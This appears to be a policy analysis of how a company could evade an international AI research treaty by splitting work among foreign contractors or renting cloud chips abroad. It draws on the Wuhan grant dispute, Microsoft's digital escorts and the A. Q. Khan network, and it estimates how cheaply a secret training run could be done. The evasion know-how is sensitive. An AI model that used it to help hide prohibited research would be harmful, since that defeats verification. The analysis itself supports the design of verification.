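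A state could make suppliers liable whether they knew or not, as BIS did for exporters in its suspended rule on affiliates. This would close the gap for contractors within the parties' reach, but it would put every small programming firm at risk for things it had no way to discover, and many would turn down harmless work. A duty to ask seems more workable. For jobs above a certain size, the supplier would have to obtain a signed statement of purpose from the client. An innocent supplier would then be safe, and a client who lied would have committed an offense much easier to prove than the research itself. Scher makes a similar argument for registering research plans in advance, since anyone who bypasses the register can no longer call the violation an accident.

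Scher also proposes that companies periodically submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each asserting that no restricted research is under way. This would be inexpensive, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. Rewards for informants may be more promising. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A contractor's employee in C has no obligation to A but might still report violations for the money. Dividing up the work weakens this remedy too, because employees who don't know the work's purpose won't know there is anything to report.

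### US funding of virus research in Wuhan

A dispute over pathogen research shows how these problems arise when the client is a government that is, at least officially, trying to obey its own restriction. The money was a grant, which usually gives the funder less control than a contract, but it passed through an intermediary to a foreign laboratory in much the same way.

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function research, namely projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread in mammals by the respiratory route. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a framework for reviewing such projects.

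Five months before the pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had awarded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a grant to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed $598,611 of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a subaward between 2014 and 2019, according to GAO's *NIH Could Take Additional Actions to Manage Risks Involving Foreign Subrecipients* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors. The institute's work under the grant included experiments that combined natural bat coronaviruses with SARS and MERS viruses to make hybrids.

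According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards* (2023), officials at the NIH institute responsible for the grant read EcoHealth's annual progress report in May 2016 and wrote that the work might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied eleven days later that the hybrids were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It offered to stop and inform NIH if one grew much faster than expected. In July the officials agreed that the pause did not apply and made the offer a condition of the grant. In 2018 they decided that the new framework did not apply either. From then on, EcoHealth had to notify them immediately if a virus grew more than one log (tenfold) better than the natural strain.

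Critics argue that this was gain-of-function research and that NIH should have stopped it, and the Washington Times (2023) states it as fact. They say that a laboratory that builds new combinations of dangerous viruses and finds that some grow better has enhanced them, whatever it expected beforehand. NIH and EcoHealth reply that the pause depended on what people could reasonably anticipate, and that nobody anticipated such a result from these bat viruses. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not in the sense the government regulates. The inspector general's auditors took no position because they considered it a scientific question outside their expertise.

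Both sides can be right under their own definitions, which is a good reason to worry about definitions based on a forecast. Here the officials making the forecast relied heavily on information from EcoHealth, which would have lost funding if they had decided the other way. The 2025 AI draft also relies on a forecast, since it restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Scher concedes that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The NIH officials at least had an instruction to err on the side of inclusion when deciding whether to refer a project for further review under the 2017 framework, though the auditors recommended that NIH check whether staff were following that instruction.

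The tenfold limit should have worked better, since a laboratory can measure growth, but it failed because NIH received the measurement late. EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due in September 2019. NIH's rules required it to follow up on a missing report within 30 days, but it did not ask for this one until July 2021, and the report arrived that August. NIH then concluded that a virus had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. EcoHealth disputes that the experiment showed enhanced growth and says it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. NIH could not establish whether the two were the same. The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that a passage in an annual report is not immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had ever clearly explained how or how quickly to notify it.

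An AI agreement could set a comparable trigger, such as an unexpected jump in a test score. It would work only if inspectors received the result whether or not the contractor thought it worth reporting.

The US government changed its approach in May 2025 with an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which criticizes the previous administration's oversight as insufficient. According to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order ends present and future federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in other countries whose oversight the US considers inadequate. Part of this test is now easy to apply, because checking whether a laboratory is in China requires no forecast, but judging whether the research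 is "dangerous" still does.

The order also told officials to replace a 2024 oversight policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the policy was due to take effect the day after the order and that universities had prepared for it. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomes parts of the order but warns that it also threatens research that protects people from pandemics. Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* notes that the order asks for a separate strategy on research done in the United States without federal money. A funding rule applies only to those who take the funds, and Larkmoor would be paying its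 contractor with its own money, so A would need a law that applies to private spending.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft, which runs cloud systems for the department, relies on engineers in China, India and Europe. In July 2025 the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica revealed how the company had got around this requirement for nearly a decade. An engineer in China would file a maintenance request. An American with a security clearance, known as a digital escort, would then join the engineer in an online meeting and enter the engineer's commands into the Pentagon's system. Because the engineer had no direct access, the arrangement formally satisfied the rule.

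Here the computers were in the home country and the experts were abroad, the reverse of Larkmoor's arrangement. The case is a good test of any restriction that depends on one person supervising another's technical work.

The supervision failed mainly because the escorts did not understand what they were entering. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Insight Global, a staffing firm that supplied escorts, advertised the job at $18 an hour and up, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only preferred. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of these sessions a month. Under federal guidelines for maintenance on government premises, escorts were already supposed to be technically qualified.

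Cost explains much of this. Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the cloud directly. Indy Crowley, who negotiated for Microsoft, told ProPublica that this would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive. An escort able to judge an engineer's work would presumably have cost about as much as an engineer, so qualified supervision would have used up most of the savings.

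Several people involved warned Microsoft about the risk. In 2024 a former Insight Global contractor complained to a Defense Department hotline, and the inspector general of the department's IT agency closed the case that August and referred it to management. Senior officials said they had never heard of the escorts, while Microsoft says it disclosed them. Microsoft's February 2025 security plan, which ProPublica obtained, makes both accounts understandable. Two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan explains that screened operators escort "non-screened personnel". It does not mention that some of these people were foreigners working in China, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company. Microsoft hired and paid Kratos, the firm that assessed its compliance, but Kratos denies that its clients pay for a favorable result.

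Microsoft defended the system by saying that foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data, and that automated code reviews and a separate approval process provided further protection. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said that audit logs and other controls left minimal risk. There is no public evidence that an escorted engineer ever attacked a government system, but the escorts were not well placed to notice an attack.

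Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work in July 2025. The next month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acknowledged that the program had been an attempt to comply with contracting rules, and ProPublica reported that he was ordering an investigation and a new outside audit. In September the Pentagon began requiring technically qualified escorts. It also required logs that identify the escort and the engineer, give their countries of origin and record each command, according to ProPublica. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that a December law then banned access from China and other adversarial countries. The ban includes indirect access, so it covers the person giving the instructions as well as the one at the keyboard. Larkmoor's engineer in B never touches a chip, so an AI agreement would also need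 to include indirect access to cover that engineer.

Accounts of the law differ on whom it excludes. Dudley and Burke describe a ban on anyone based in the listed countries, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes one on people physically located there. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis written before the president signed the bill, describes a ban on those countries' citizens, even under American supervision. A Chinese citizen working remotely from Toronto would be allowed under a location test but barred under a citizenship test, while an American working from Shanghai would be barred only under the location test.

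Automated AI research would make supervision even harder. A compliance officer reviewing experiments written by AI agents would be in the same position as the escort, but with much more to read. Scher suggests having an AI system screen research code and pass only suspicious cases to people. This would reduce the amount people have to review and might help with their lack of skills, but outside inspectors would still need to confirm that the screening happened every time and that nobody had tricked the system.

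### Contract terms and their limits

Governments and large companies already try to control distant suppliers through contracts. The basic tool is a flow-down clause, which requires a contractor to put certain terms into its own subcontracts so that they pass down the chain. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require defense contractors to notify the government if "any subcontractor or supplier at any tier" came under a particular ban. A party to an AI agreement could require every contract for AI development to include similar clauses banning restricted research at every level.

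Each firm in a contracting chain normally enforces a flow-down clause against the next one down, so the clause can fail below any firm that doesn't enforce it. Firms sometimes forget, even without bad intentions. The HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed 12 of EcoHealth's agreements with its subrecipients and found that some left out required information. If Larkmoor wants the research done, it has no reason to enforce the clause. The May 2025 order on pathogens partly avoids this by requiring the recipient at the top to certify that it does not fund dangerous gain-of-function research abroad, which gives the government someone at home to penalize. Under a similar rule in nuclear inspections, states declare certain research done on their behalf anywhere in the world.

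Audit rights let the client, or an inspector acting for the client's government, examine a contractor's records. EcoHealth had a duty to ensure access to the Wuhan institute's records, and the institute cooperated with its monitoring for several years but stopped after the Covid-19 outbreak began. NIH could not demand the records from the institute, because a US agency has no direct relationship with a subrecipient. The Intercept (2023) reported that NIH ended the subaward in August 2022. This stopped future payments but produced no laboratory notebooks. NIH often doesn't receive ordinary audit reports either, as the HHS Office of Inspector General found in *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports for Foreign Grant Recipients*.

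A client has the most influence over a contractor before paying, so a contract could make payment depend on the contractor delivering attested logs from its chips with the results. The contractor could still do the sensitive part on other chips and leave it out of the logs. A log of one harmless-looking task also does not show what other work the client will combine that task with.

A register of subcontractors might reveal the combination if it listed everyone working for Larkmoor and what each was doing. The United States has a public register of federal subawards, but recipients must report only subawards of at least $30,000, and only those to organizations they pay directly (the first tier). EcoHealth failed to report its subawards for at least five years before NIH noticed in 2020. The second tier was a bigger gap, because GAO found that the Wuhan institute had received another $815,109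 from the US Agency for International Development, more than it got under the NIH grant. That money went through the University of California, Davis, and then EcoHealth, so nobody had to report the institute's subaward. Two other awards, to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, were harder to find because they were in the name of one of its institutes.

An AI register would need to include every tier, name the beneficial owners and use a much lower threshold. On the draft's optimistic assumptions about chip speed, eight H100s could repeat the original transformer experiments in about an hour and a half, and renting them for that long costs less than $100.

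## Renting computing power abroad

Larkmoor could also do the research itself and rent only the chips. It would then need an account with a company that has chips in state C, but no laboratory or contractor there. The usual arrangement is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing power over a network and runs its own software on it. The engineer in state B logs in, starts an experiment and downloads the results, without anyone at the data center needing to know what the experiment was for.

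### The chain from chip to customer

Several companies may stand between a chip and the person using it. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, investors including a Singapore venture capital firm set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani planned to buy its newest servers from Aivres, which assembles them around Nvidia chips, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The chain can be longer than this, since many cloud companies also lease space in someone else's building and some sell time in bulk to resellers.

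| Link | What it does | What it can normally observe |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Buys servers and leases them out | Where the chips are, who leases them, the payments |
| Data center operator | Supplies the building, electricity and cooling | Its tenant's name, power use, who enters the building |
| Cloud provider | Runs the machines and sells time on them | The account holder, the payments, which chips are busy and for how long, the volume of network traffic |
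| Reseller | Buys time and sells it on | The next buyer's name and payments |
| Customer | Runs the software | The work itself |

One company often does several of these jobs. Google, for example, owns chips, runs data centers and sells cloud services. When different companies do them, each mostly knows only the companies it deals with directly. If Larkmoor buys from a reseller, the cloud provider has the reseller's name on the account, and the owner of the building has only the cloud provider's name.

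A provider can learn something about a customer's work from power use and network traffic. A large training run keeps many chips busy together for weeks, and their power use tends to rise and fall in step as they alternate between calculating and exchanging results. A chatbot's traffic follows its users' waking hours. A provider could probably use these patterns to tell a big training run from a busy chatbot, but it could not tell a permitted training run from a prohibited one of the same size. An experiment on eight chips would look like many other small jobs.

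Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that providers have the technical capability to monitor customers' work but generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy. A provider that monitored routinely would probably lose customers, many of whom are working on trade secrets. It could see more, with less intrusion, if the customer used a managed platform, where the provider supplies the training software as well as the chips. Companies can train models on these platforms too, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a pending US bill by the think tank IAPS. Larkmoor would presumably prefer to rent machines without the provider's software, so that the provider would see less of its work.

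### Why US export controls did not apply

US chip controls apply when an item crosses a border or changes hands. A chip sold to a data center in Malaysia is an export to Malaysia. When a customer in Beijing later logs in to use it, the chip doesn't move, so the question is whether selling remote access to it counts as an export.

A company asked BIS how the agency's rules applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, an older way of pooling scattered machines. The company explained that a provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS (2009) replied that the rules did not cover the service, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

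There were exceptions. Sending controlled software, or unpublished technical instructions for using the service, to a customer counts as an export. A provider also needs a license if it knows that its service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. An AI agreement could add restricted research to a list of such uses. But like the knowledge tests for contractors, this rule would rarely apply to a provider that cannot see the work.

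BIS's treatment of the results is odder because, at least in the case it considered, data can leave the country without anyone being its exporter. BIS reasoned that when a foreign customer takes data out of a US cloud, the customer gets the main benefit, so the provider is not the exporter. But the customer is not the exporter either, because the rules require an exporter to be in the United States.

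Later opinions extended this approach. In 2011 BIS decided that letting a foreign technician maintain a provider's servers does not export the customers' content to that technician, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to software that foreign customers use on a US server without downloading it.

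None of these opinions was about AI. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, 13 years after BIS adopted its reading of cloud services. Tan explains that BIS could have restricted rentals from foreign data centers without changing that reading, by attaching conditions to the licenses for exporting chips to them, but it historically did not. It had fewer tools for data centers inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan suggests that the government may have left rentals alone partly on purpose, to keep track of what Chinese companies were doing, preserve sales for American firms and keep some leverage for later negotiations.

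In November 2026, BIS narrowed its position with a rule on data centers that serve Chinese customers. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that the rule does not entirely overturn the earlier position. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals, which lawyers and officials had generally treated as lawful before the rule.

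An AI agreement could easily repeat the omission. If it controlled where chips go and who owns them but not who uses them, Larkmoor could rent computing power in C without breaking any rule on chips. The 2025 draft's ban on assisting prohibited research would cover some of this, but the provider in C would have no duty.

### What Chinese companies have rented

Since 2022, another country's export controls have given Chinese companies good reason to rent computing power abroad. Their rentals are the best evidence of how much a company can get this way. The rentals are only analogous to evading a treaty, because the companies' own government had not banned the research. The companies could also sign large contracts in their own names, which Larkmoor could not safely do. Their rentals therefore indicate how much the market can supply, but are a poor guide to how much a company could rent in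 secret.

The largest relationship seems to be ByteDance's with Oracle, the American software and cloud company. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, credit it with making Johor, a Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, the world's second largest AI hub. A more recent report concerns Nscale, a British cloud company. It has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times article. The main deals with public details are these:

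| Customer | Provider | Where the chips are | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle | Johor, Malaysia | No confirmed count | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | 36,000 B200 chips, worth about $2.5 billion | w.media |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | Japan | 15,000 B200s, for $1.2 billion | Tan |
| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 chips | AIAIAI.FYI |
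| INF Tech | An Indonesian data center | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Tan |
| Alibaba | Not named | Southeast Asia | No figure | Tan |

The B200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's, and a B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100. US rules barred Nvidia from selling these chips to Chinese customers. Some of the figures are for planned hardware, since in March 2026 Aolani was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware and would have to grow about 25-fold to fulfil its deal with ByteDance.

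ByteDance also had ordinary reasons to want chips outside China. The Decoder reports that it earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. According to the same report, it planned to use the Malaysian chips for research outside China and to serve customers worldwide. Renting chips abroad, like running a foreign laboratory, is therefore weak evidence that a company is offshoring restricted research.

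Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries to those in the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. US surveillance law lets the government obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. A company hiding restricted research would have an even stronger preference for third countries.

#### How much in total

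Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent, and the companies may not know either. There are two serious public estimates.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and thinks the real number is probably near the bottom of that range. The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists and others have reported. For the upper bound, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what the leading US AI companies use leaves about 11 million. King then sorts through a miscellaneous group of buyers and arrives at about 9 million available to rent, which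 is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably be renting.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead uses a Monte Carlo simulation. Its author gave each known or suspected group of rented chips a range of plausible sizes, then had a computer repeatedly pick a value from each range and add them up. The ranges covered clusters for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, along with American, European and other Asian data centers, and a multiplier accounted for undiscovered rentals. The median total was about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest single uncertainty was the size of the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor.

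The figures of 670,000 and a million both rely heavily on public reports of the same deals, so they don't independently confirm each other. The multiplier for undiscovered rentals is necessarily a guess. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none gave an answer.

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates China's computing power from the chatbots, video generators and training runs that its chips have to support. It reaches about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for everything China owns or rents, almost exactly the total in the first article. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because the second estimate depends on the assumption that 20 percent of the chips are working at any moment. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent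 it would be 1.9 million. The article also does not directly estimate how many of the chips are rented.

Even so, the rentals are clearly large. By ChinaTalk's numbers, they make up more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies, and more than China's own chipmakers have supplied. King's lower bound is close to Epoch AI's median estimate, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China.

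Sources disagree about how useful the chips are for training. ChinaTalk argues that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using them for large training runs. Such delays would be a serious obstacle if one run were spread over chips in several countries, because the chips exchange results constantly. They matter much less when all the chips are in one building in Johor and only the person giving instructions is in Beijing. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. Larkmoor's engineer in B could presumably use chips in C in the same way.

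### What a prohibited training run would cost

Suppose Larkmoor rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of their peak speed:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

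The 2025 draft prohibits training outright above this level. Specialist cloud companies commonly charged $2 to $4 an hour for an H100 in 2025, and prices vary a lot with demand. The table assumes $3 an hour and compares the large rental with a single eight-chip server, which is enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalog.

| 30-day rental | 1,000 H100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 720,000 | 5,760 |
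| Operations at 40 percent of peak speed | About 10²⁴ FLOP | About 8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Position under the draft | At the prohibition line | Just under the reporting threshold |
| Cost at $3 per chip-hour | About $2.2 million | About $17,000 |
| Power drawn by the servers | About 1.3 megawatts | About 10 kilowatts |

Forty percent may be slightly too high. DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours imply about 30 percent on the same basis. At that rate, the large run would take 39 days and cost around $2.8 million. On the draft's more optimistic assumptions about chip speed, it would take less than 12 days. The price is also uncertain. Tencent's deal in Japan works out at about $3 an hour for each B200 if the contract lasts three years, and less if it is longer, so a big customer might pay well under $3 for an older H100. Larkmoor would also need to pay for failed runs and earlier experiments, which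 could easily cost more than the final run.

Still, a few million dollars is not much for a large company. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, buying 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, and the buyer would then have to hide a large cluster. Renting them for a month costs about a fourteenth as much, and Larkmoor would have no hardware to hide afterward.

A provider would notice the 1,000-chip rental. The chips have to be close together and joined by a fast network, so a customer usually has to reserve them, sign a contract and talk to the provider's engineers. The provider would probably also check whether the customer could pay. The small rental, by contrast, is one ordinary server, since an H100 server normally holds eight chips, and many providers will rent one to anyone with a credit card.

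But a provider may notice a customer without suspecting it. One that has just leased 36,000 chips to ByteDance has no particular reason to find an order for 1,000 strange. The draft's limits are low compared with what companies now routinely rent. Tan describes INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips as far too few to train a new frontier model, but if they perform like B200s, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days. Tencent's chips in Japan could do it in less than a day.

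These comparisons describe a market without an agreement. If parties had shut down most large training runs, an order for 1,000 chips from a new customer in C might look much more unusual, at least to a provider that was looking for suspicious orders. The single server would still look ordinary, because people would still rent servers like it for permitted research and for work unrelated to language models.

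### Where the rentable chips are

There is no good public count of rentable AI chips by country. The available figures show only who owns the chips or where data centers are.

King estimates that cloud companies headquartered in the United States own about 80 percent of the advanced AI computing power sold since 2022. That share may be a little high, because King gives the same figure, 16 million H100-equivalents, in an upper bound that includes miscellaneous buyers. The largest owners also use many of their chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* explains that the biggest technology companies, apart from Meta, rent out part of their computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud providers.

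The closest figures on location come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracks the electrical capacity of data centers. It puts the United States at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and China at more than 24. The rest of the Asia-Pacific region has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14, and Latin America has about 2. So about 28 percent of this capacity is outside the United States and China.

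That is a rough stand-in for the share of rentable AI chips, because it includes data centers that store email and stream films, and AI chips may well be more concentrated in the United States than data centers in general. But it gives an idea of how much would lie outside an agreement that only those two countries had joined. The 28 percent includes Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia, where the Chinese rentals are.

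The parties could control some of that computing power through the companies that own it. Oracle's data center in Johor is in Malaysia, but US law could forbid Oracle to rent it out for restricted research. The United States would have a weaker claim to jurisdiction over Nscale, Aolani or Tencent's Japanese provider, unless Britain, the Cayman Islands or Japan had their own arrangements with the parties. If nearly every state joined, as Scher and colleagues expect, much less computing power would remain out of the parties' reach.

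The supply of rentable chips outside the agreement could shrink a lot and still be big enough. One percent of King's 9 million rentable H100-equivalents is 90,000, enough for 90 training runs like Larkmoor's at once. Other customers would already be using most of those chips, but Larkmoor needs only 1,000 of them for a month, or eight for an early experiment. Bringing more countries into the agreement would therefore limit the number of large runs outside it before it prevented them entirely.

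The supply of computing power outside also depends on new chips arriving, as the weeks since the November rule have shown. Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. But a halt in shipments does not affect the chips already in Johor, which should keep working for years.

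## The A. Q. Khan network and how it used third countries

In 2002 and 2003, a small factory outside Kuala Lumpur made centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear weapons program. The order came from a businessman in Dubai who worked with the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Malaysia, where ByteDance now rents chips, was a third country in this trade, meaning one that lies on the route of an activity but is neither its origin nor its final beneficiary. Khan's network relied on several such countries. Its activities there are fairly well documented, though some of the evidence comes from people who were under arrest.

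In 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that was a contractor for Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in gas centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin very fast. The same machines can make reactor fuel or material for bombs. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan visited the enrichment plant many times without clearance and had 16 days of unsupervised access to two German centrifuge designs that he was translating. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, using the P-1, a centrifuge that Khan's laboratory had adapted from one of the German designs. A faster model, the P-2, was based on the other. In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed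 and selling the surplus.

### The Libyan order

Libya later said it had been in contact with Khan since 1984 but had not felt ready for an enrichment program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Talks between 1989 and 1991 led to an agreement on P-1 technology. In 1997 Libyan officials met Khan in Istanbul and asked for centrifuges, and the network started deliveries that year with 20 assembled P-1s and parts for 200 more. Laufer dates the large order to September 2000, when Libya received two sample P-2s and asked for parts for 10,000. Each P-2 has around 100 parts, so Khan had to find about a million parts.

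The network also sold Libya a nuclear weapon design and uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into the centrifuges. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from a London defense think tank, the CIA believed the Libyans had paid $100 million, but the Libyans told American officials who raised this figure that they had thought the price was $200 million.

Khan had mostly sold used Pakistani centrifuges and drawings to Iran and North Korea. Those would not fill an order for a million parts, so the network divided the work among private firms. The table draws on accounts by the Malaysian police, Blackford and Salisbury, which appear below. Its last column shows whether each country belonged to the Zangger Committee or the Nuclear Suppliers Group, two informal groups that agree on which nuclear exports their members should control.

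| Country | What people or firms there reportedly supplied | In the suppliers' clubs? |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Valves and other components, and machine tools for the Malaysian factory | Yes |
| Turkey | Centrifuge motors, frequency converters, power supplies | Yes |
| South Africa | Piping and equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges and drawing it off | Yes |
| Spain and Italy | Machines for a workshop in Libya, and training for its technicians | Yes |
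| Malaysia | Aluminum casings, pumps and other stationary parts | No |
| Singapore | 300 metric tons of aluminum | No |
| United Arab Emirates (Dubai) | Front companies, storage and shipping | No |

Much of the equipment therefore came from countries that had agreed to control it. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) describes most of the central figures as well-to-do people who exploited gaps in export law and the ambiguity of dual-use goods, mainly out of greed. Perkovich (2006), reviewing a book on the network, highlights the book's theme that nuclear proliferation can occur without breaking international criminal law. The Malaysian factory is the clearest example of this.

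### The factory in Shah Alam

Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, was a new subsidiary of a Malaysian oil services group. It had a permanent staff of about 30 and made parts for cars and the oil and gas industry. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an account of its work for the network that February, four months after the seizure that exposed the company.

B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan who ran a computer company in Dubai, approached SCOPE in 2001 with an order for components worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. (Laufer gives $13 million, probably the ringgit figure with the wrong currency.) SCOPE's staff understood that the components were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. SCOPE bought the aluminum from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metals company. No export control covered the grades it bought, so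 the purchase attracted no attention.

Tahir also sent a consultant, Urs Tinner, whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner chose and installed the machines. He took back the drawings whenever a component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this. Many of them told the police that he also erased the drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk and his own personnel file.

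The factory made 14 types of component and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. An earlier packing list was addressed to a different Dubai company, but Tinner had that consignment delivered to yet another company. SCOPE's papers contained nothing about Libya. As far as the police could establish, only Tahir and Tinner knew of any arrangements beyond Dubai.

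The police listed nine types of part from the last shipment, totaling 25,442 pieces. The shipment included 10,549 positioners but only 400 clamp holders, so it could not have completed even the stationary half of most of the machines. Laufer gives 25,000 parts for the entire contract, which would leave nothing for the three earlier shipments. Blackford (2005) reports in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* that SCOPE had contracted to make about 15 percent of all the components the network needed. That would be around 150,000 parts, which fits four shipments much better.

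#### Whether anyone broke the law

The Inspector General of Police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. Malaysia's nuclear licensing act did not cover the parts. Malaysia was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires safeguards when a state exports equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material, but the treaty does not list such equipment. The Zangger Committee keeps a list, but Malaysia was not a member. The police added that even the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that Malaysia had not signed, would not have covered the parts. Blackford shows that this is wrong, because the protocol would have required Malaysia to report the exports. But the police's conclusion that SCOPE had broken no law seems correct.

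The claim that SCOPE's staff and managers knew nothing should be treated with more caution. The police relied heavily on Tahir and the staff, and the government was plainly embarrassed. Kamaluddin Abdullah, the prime minister's son, was the largest shareholder in the parent company. The opposition politician Lim Kit Siang called for an all-party inquiry so that people could believe the police finding that cleared the company.

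The story is plausible for the workers. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's nuclear experts, who said they could not tell which machine the parts belonged to without seeing much more of it. A machinist who saw one drawing at a time would have had even less information. The police said an observer had to know about the network to understand what the parts were for. The same is true of the programming jobs that Larkmoor might divide among contractors.

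### Three uses of a third country

Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks*, uses Malaysia to show how a smuggling network can exploit a country. The network can manufacture goods there, ship them through, or have brokers there arrange the deals. These activities leave ‘footprints’ of different sizes. Salisbury takes the term from business writing, where it usually refers to physical space.

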